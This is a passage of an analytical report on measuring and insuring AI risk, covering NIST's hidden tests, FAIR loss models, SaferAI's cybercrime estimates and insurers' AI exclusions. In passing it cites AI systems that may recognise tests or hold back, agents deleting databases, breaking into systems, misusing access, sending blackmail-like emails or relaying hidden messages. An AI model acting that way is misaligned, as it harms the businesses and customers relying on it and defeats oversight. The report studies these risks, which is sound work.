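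The CSF has never depended on a measure of total risk. A company that goes from achieving 60 of the framework's 106 outcomes to achieving 90 knows which gaps it has closed, but it can't tell from the framework how many break-ins it has avoided. Organisations have still used the CSF since 2014 to decide what to do next and to explain their defences to directors and customers. The lack of a risk measure therefore can't by itself disqualify a similar framework for AI, although the CSF's popularity doesn't prove that it prevents attacks.

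### NIST's hidden tests

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme to improve part of AI measurement. NIST invites organisations to supply data that nobody else has, along with a task to perform on them (NIST, 2026). Developers can volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. This addresses two of the weaknesses Bean and colleagues found, because a model can't have trained on questions its developer never saw, and readers can judge whether a small difference in scores could be due to chance.

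The first three tasks involve analysing images. NIST describes them as controlling quantum dots (tiny structures used in quantum research), curating variants in the human genome, and recognising events that matter for public safety. The programme began with results from only one model, so there was nothing to compare it with. The programme is supposed to grow through four phases to hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

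These tasks measure whether a model is useful for particular work, but none measures bias, dangerous capabilities or what an agent does with its permissions. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. For example, a hospital could not conclude from a good score on genome images that a model would read its X-rays correctly. Hiding the data prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still detect that it is being tested.

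NIST evaluates dangerous capabilities separately, through CAISI. Its joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. Construct validity is much less of a problem for hacking tests than for bias tests, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't. Success is good evidence of ability, but failure is weaker evidence of inability, since the model may have lacked the right tools or held back.

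### What an organisation can still check

The CSF assumes that someone can check whether an organisation has achieved an outcome. For AI, whether this is possible depends on whether the check needs the model to behave as it would outside a test. The bank that capped refunds at $50 can have its email model request a $60 refund and see whether the payment system refuses. The result is the same even if the model recognises the test. The bank can also check that it can revoke the model's access and that its logs record every action.

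A promise that the model will not misuse its access is much harder to check. The bank could run 1,000 trial conversations without a problem and still not know how the model would behave with real customers, if the model could tell the trials from real conversations. It would learn more by reviewing a random sample of real refunds every week, including some that the model had described as routine. The bank would then find some mistakes only after they had affected customers, which is tolerable for refunds of up to $50 but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers of such a model need to know before release how it will behave, so they have to rely most heavily on tests that the model might recognise.

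## Can cyber loss models and insurance price AI harm?

The bank that caps refunds at $50 knows the most its email model can pay any one customer. Its directors may also want to know how much the model's mistakes will cost in an average year and in a bad one. The German Marshall Fund's *Quantifying Risk* points out that the CSF gives them no tools to measure this. Many companies therefore use a loss model such as FAIR and insure against part of the loss.

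Cyber loss models and insurance can price AI accidents reasonably well when the accidents happen often enough for their frequency to be measured. For a catastrophe, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed probability, as it does for the worst cyberattacks.

### How FAIR works

FAIR defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) divides each half into parts that an analyst can estimate separately:

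- Threat event frequency is how often someone or something acts in a way that could cause a loss.
- Susceptibility is the probability that such an act succeeds. Multiplying it by the threat event frequency gives the loss event frequency.
- Primary loss is the direct cost of an event, such as lost business and repairs.
- Secondary loss comes from how customers, regulators and others react. It follows only some events, so it has a probability of its own.

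The expected loss in a year is therefore:

threat event frequency × susceptibility × (primary loss + probability of secondary loss × secondary loss)

Suppose criminals make an average of four serious ransomware attempts a year on a regional bank. Its defences stop all but the most capable 5% of attackers, so the bank can expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. Each successful attack costs $2 million directly, and has a 50% chance of leading to another $3 million in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The expected loss is 4 × 5% × ($2 million + 50% × $3 million), or $700,000 a year.

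No actual year would look like that average. Analysts therefore run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out the year thousands of times with random results. With the bank's numbers, 10,000 simulated years would come out roughly like this:

| Loss in the year | Simulated years |
|---|---|
| None | 8,200 |
| $2 million or more | 1,800 |
| $5 million or more | 950 |
| $10 million or more | 50 |

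In a real analysis, each fixed number would be a range, such as two to eight attempts a year, and the computer would draw a new value from every range each time. The result is a loss curve, which shows the probability of losing more than any given amount. The directors can compare the curve with the bank's risk tolerance and estimate what a safeguard is worth. If a second proof of identity at login halved the attackers' success rate, it would save an average of $350,000 a year and be well worth buying for $100,000.

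Critics call such results guesswork, according to *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on Risk.net. They are partly right, because nobody has a reliable count of failed ransomware attempts. But a director who thinks four attempts a year is too low can ask for a higher figure and see how much the result changes, which is harder to do with a risk labelled only "high".

### An agent that deletes records

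The FAIR Institute says a threat can be technological and can cause harm by accident, so an analyst using FAIR may treat the bank's own AI agent as a threat.

Suppose an agent cleans up customer records and does 12,500 jobs a year. In one job out of 5,000, it tries to delete records it should have kept, which amounts to 2.5 attempts a year. An approval step or a backup prevents the loss 80% of the time. Each of the remaining deletions costs $40,000 to fix, and one in ten of them also leads to $500,000 in fines and compensation. The expected loss is 2.5 × 20% × ($40,000 + 10% × $500,000), or $45,000 a year.

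| Input | With a ransomware gang | With the bank's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often the threat meets the asset | How often criminals reach the bank's systems | How many jobs the agent does |
| Probability that it acts | Depends on the likely gain, the effort and the risk of arrest | The agent's error rate |
| Skill against defences | Whether the gang can beat the bank's controls | No meaning, because the agent already has access |
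| Susceptibility | Share of attempts that succeed | Share of wrong deletions that nobody stops or reverses |
| Primary and secondary loss | Cost of the attack and its aftermath | Cost of the deletion and its aftermath |

The only part of the model that no longer applies is the comparison between the attacker's skill and the bank's defences, and even that would apply again if the agent started breaking into systems, as OpenAI's did. The first input is easier to measure for the agent than for the gang, since the bank can log every job the agent does.

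The error rate is less dependable because it can change whenever the supplier updates the model. The errors may also come in clusters, since an agent that misreads an instruction once may misread it in every similar job that day. An average of 2.5 wrong deletions a year could then mean 25 in one afternoon and none for the rest of the decade. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, another version of FAIR, however, assumes that the risk factors are statistically independent.

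Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. In *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, a FAIR Institute article about measuring how well controls work, Wan concedes that there is no firm rule. An agent weighs many inputs to make a decision, and a person's disagreement with that decision does not prove it was wrong. Wan considers it more reliable to measure overall results, such as a major financial loss. That would catch the deletions but miss an agent that passes a message through a calendar invitation without causing any loss.

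### The FAIR Institute's estimates for AI

The FAIR Institute has applied its method to AI in much the same way in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*. The playbook gives a sample finding that employees have a 5% chance of leaking company secrets through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million, for an expected loss of $250,000. This is an ordinary data leak by a new route, so it suits a cyber loss model well.

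The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* gives a harder example, in which an agent checks 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. In 0.5% of checks, it sends something that reads like a legal threat or blackmail. Each such email costs $50,000 to $250,000 directly, and the institute estimates the total at $6 million to $12 million a year.

The institute counts 2.5 bad emails a week, but 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 a day. At that rate, the direct costs alone would be about $46 million to $228 million a year. The institute recommends that a person approve every email, which is sensible at either rate because the proposed safeguards are priced at only $80,000. The example shows that a rough estimate can be enough for a decision, and that a precise-looking total may be unreliable.

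Martin Stanley of NIST has warned that the fixed measurements used in cybersecurity are "out the window" for AI, because a system may answer similar questions differently. The FAIR Institute replies that its model already uses scenarios and ranges. This is a fair reply to the problem of varying answers, but an analyst still needs evidence to set the limits of a range.

FAIR also measures risk only for what The Open Group calls the "primary stakeholder", the party that owns the asset and bears the loss. The engineering company would therefore count what a discrimination lawsuit might cost it, but not the pay that wrongly rejected women lose. An analyst could add the lost pay, but not a price for the unfairness, because people don't agree on one.

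### When the answer is only the assumption

Suppose a developer fears that its model could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, such as an epidemic. One adviser puts the probability at one in a million per year and another at one in a hundred. The expected annual loss is $1 million by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. The developer could ignore the first figure, but the second might exceed its revenue.

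A simulation doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because its result depends on how likely the analyst assumes each probability in the range to be, and there are no data to support that choice. If the analyst treats every probability in the range as equally likely, the average is about 0.5%, and the expected loss is $5 billion. If the analyst uses the same range but treats each tenfold step as equally likely, so that the true figure is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the expected loss is about $1.1 billion.

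Ten years without a disaster would be only weak evidence about which adviser was right. Even if the true annual probability of a disaster were one in a hundred, the developer would have a 90% chance of getting through the decade without one (0.99¹⁰).

The developer can still work backwards from the cost of a safeguard to the probability that would justify it. If a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the probability, it pays for itself as long as the probability is at least one in 5,000. The advisers may still disagree about whether the probability is above or below that level, but they don't need to agree on an exact figure.

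A cyberattack that shut down the electricity supply of several countries would raise the same problem, so it is not unique to AI. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* explains that past data on such losses are sparse, partly because victims hide their losses. Analysts therefore use hypothetical scenarios, whose assumptions differ so much that the results are hard to compare.

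### Heavy tails

Losses are heavy-tailed if a few extreme events make up most of the total. Statisticians often describe them with the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds some amount *x* is:

P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

Here *m* is the smallest loss in the distribution and the exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. The average loss is α*m*/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

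For example, with α = 1 and a smallest loss of $100,000, losses above $1 million are a tenth as common as losses above $100,000 but ten times as large. Each tenfold band of losses therefore adds the same amount to the average, about $230,000. The bands continue without limit, so the average is infinite.

| Exponent α | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
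| 1.5 | $300,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 | No finite average | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.7 | No finite average | 1 in 130 |

Real losses can't be infinite, because there is only so much to destroy. In practice, the lack of a finite average means that the average of past losses never stabilizes. A company might record losses for 20 years and then suffer one larger than all the others combined.

Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail of cyber losses is. Some have estimated exponents of 1 or below for most of the data they examined. *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), from the security research firm Cyentia, found instead that a decade of publicly known losses fitted a lognormal distribution, with a typical loss of about $200,000. Such a distribution always has a finite average, although the average can be well above the typical loss. If one loss in ten exceeded $2.6 million, for example, the average would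 be about $1.5 million. The two kinds of distribution can look alike for ordinary losses but differ enormously for rare, very large ones, on which there is little data.

*SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviewed the empirical research and concluded that neither typical nor extreme losses from cyber incidents are exceptional. It found that researchers disagree about whether data breaches are becoming more frequent, and that stock markets have reacted less to cyber incidents over time. The review is evidence against the idea that cyber risk is uniquely hard to model, but it can't show what an unprecedented attack would cost.

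Woods and Böhme also warn against naive comparisons of security measures. Companies that spend more on security can appear to suffer more break-ins, because a bank spends more than a bakery but also attracts more criminals. Once researchers account for the threats a company faces and how exposed it is, differences in security do help explain who gets hacked. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI, since companies with the strictest controls may report the most accidents simply because they use the most AI.

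Nobody can estimate α for a catastrophe caused by AI, because there are no past losses to estimate it from. Cyber risk analysts do have past losses to work with, although they disagree about how to interpret them.

### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted crime

SaferAI, the research organisation that scored developers' safety frameworks, has made the most detailed attempt to quantify AI risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability threshold doesn't measure risk, so a developer can't use one to tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best state hackers, and estimated how AI would change each.

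Each model multiplies four factors, much as FAIR does. For ransomware attacks carried out without AI against small and medium-sized companies, the model assumes 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks a year by each group, a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds and about $0.8 million of damage per success. The total is roughly $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, spreading through the network and encrypting the files.

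Estimating the damage from even this familiar crime required some guessing. According to two sources, about 30% of victims pay the ransom, but a survey by the security company Sophos suggested at least 56%. Using the higher figure raises the estimated damage per successful attack from $815,000 to about $960,000. This uncertainty is less than 20%, compared with a factor of 10,000 for the trillion-dollar disaster.

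Murray and colleagues then asked experts how the factors would change if criminals had AI that could solve particular hacking problems from two benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. They disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the problems got harder. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every problem, regardless of difficulty.

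The human experts assessed only that one ransomware model. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts and assess all nine models. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times Claude's estimate. If Claude's estimates for the other eight models were similarly conservative, those results may be too low.

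The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The fall may be partly an artefact, because Claude tended to give narrower ranges than those used in the models without AI, which lowered the averages. An AI that could solve every problem in the benchmarks would increase the damage further. In some models AI increased the damage mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more successful or more costly.

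Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out any improvement in defences and did not model extreme losses separately. Their method also has trouble with new kinds of attack. It multiplies how often criminals carry out an attack today by the estimated effect of help from AI, so it gives zero for any attack that has never happened. Biological terrorism has happened, but so rarely that the same difficulty arises.

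They hope that regulators will one day set limits based on expected harm instead of capabilities. That could work for ransomware, which has thousands of victims a year, once the estimates improve. But a regulator assessing the risk of an engineered epidemic would face the same problem as in the example of the two advisers.

### What insurers exclude

Insurers' behaviour is useful evidence because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. These apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all such claims arising out of generative AI.

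Insurers have started to use AI exclusions. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that the industry seemed to be preparing to exclude AI. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 exclusion records in force. No "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. By September, the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too, and that most clients hadn't checked their cover.

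Thousands of policies are still a small share of those that American businesses hold. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' wording doesn't mention AI, which people in the industry call "silent AI". This may favour customers, because courts usually interpret an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it, but a customer might have to sue to find out whether a loss is covered.

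In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects exclusions to cause disputes of their own. If a chatbot drafted an advertisement, an employee rewrote half of it, and a competitor sued over a false statement in the final version, a court would have to decide whether the competitor's claim arose out of AI.

Insurers may exclude AI because the risk is too uncertain, because the law is unsettled, or because they hope to charge for AI cover separately. General liability policies also exclude most car accidents, which insurers cover through separate car insurance. An exclusion alone therefore doesn't show that insurers consider AI impossible to price. But the lack of licensed replacement cover suggests that uncertainty is part of the reason for the exclusions, at least for now.

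### What insurers cover

*Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) compared seven common kinds of insurance policy with 15 AI risks and found that cyber insurance offered the best protection. It was strong on data breaches, security flaws and technical failures, but weak on discrimination, harmful advice and actions an AI system takes by itself. Insurers rarely pay for such actions unless the customer can connect them to a security failure. Kenneally's example is the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database.

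Cyber insurance has much the same gap as the federal definition of a security incident. Cyber policies are designed to cover breaches, which are also what security teams look for.

Kenneally also compared the 15 risks with 11 security measures that cyber insurers commonly require, and estimated that on average the measures left about 78% of the risk unaddressed. Only two of the risks, security flaws in AI systems and the abuse of their computing resources, had both good insurance cover and reasonably good controls. These figures come from Kenneally's own ratings, not from claims data, so the 78% is only a rough guide. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, November 2026) reported Kenneally's more recent view that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents, and that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they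 were adding it. Kenneally now runs a company that sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so has a commercial interest in these conclusions.

Some insurers cover AI. By 2025, Munich Re and the start-up Armilla offered performance guarantees for AI systems, AXA XL and Coalition had added limited AI wording to their cyber policies, and Hiscox and QBE explicitly covered several AI risks. New firms such as Testudo were designing policies for AI alone.

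AI harm is easier to insure when both sides can tell whether the system did what was promised. Suppose a supplier gives a bank a performance guarantee that its fraud detector will catch 95% of frauds. The insurer can test the detector on old transactions, and the bank will later learn which transactions were fraudulent, so both can tell whether the guarantee was met. A similar guarantee for the hiring model would be much harder to insure, because the company never learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

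Insurers can also handle heavy tails by limiting what they pay. With α = 1 and a smallest loss of $100,000, the average loss is infinite, but the average payment under a policy with a $10 million limit is only about $560,000, which the insurer can charge for. Any loss above the limit falls on the customer and, if the customer goes bankrupt, on the victims of the harm.

### How cyber insurance developed

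Cyber insurance went through a similar stage. Insurers sold the first policies in the late 1990s with hardly any data on losses. In 2014 ISO introduced exclusions for data breaches in general liability policies, much like the new ones for AI, and companies increasingly bought separate cyber policies. In 2020, Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti were still setting out cyber insurance's unsolved technical problems in *SoK: Cyber Insurance*.

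Kenneally points out that before 2021 insurers charged too little for ransomware coverage because they didn't understand how exposed their customers were. When the claims arrived, insurers raised prices sharply and began to insist on better security, which led many companies to adopt multifactor authentication. Kenneally thinks insurers could similarly require companies to test AI output and have people approve critical decisions. Such requirements could do more than a voluntary framework, as long as insurers know which measures work.

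Losses that affect many customers at once are the hardest for insurers. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same AI model, and it can only fail for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

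Cyber insurers already face this problem because thousands of companies run the same software, and they have dealt with it mainly by excluding the worst cases. Many cyber policies don't cover failures of the power grid, the telephone network or the internet itself. When Merck claimed for its losses from NotPetya, its property insurers cited an old war exclusion, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to write clearer exclusions, and from March 2023 their cyber policies had to exclude at least state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

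The history suggests that insurers will learn to price ordinary AI accidents, perhaps after an unexpectedly large loss, and will keep excluding catastrophes. Governments can't rely on insurance premiums to make developers take catastrophic risks seriously, because insurers may not cover those risks.
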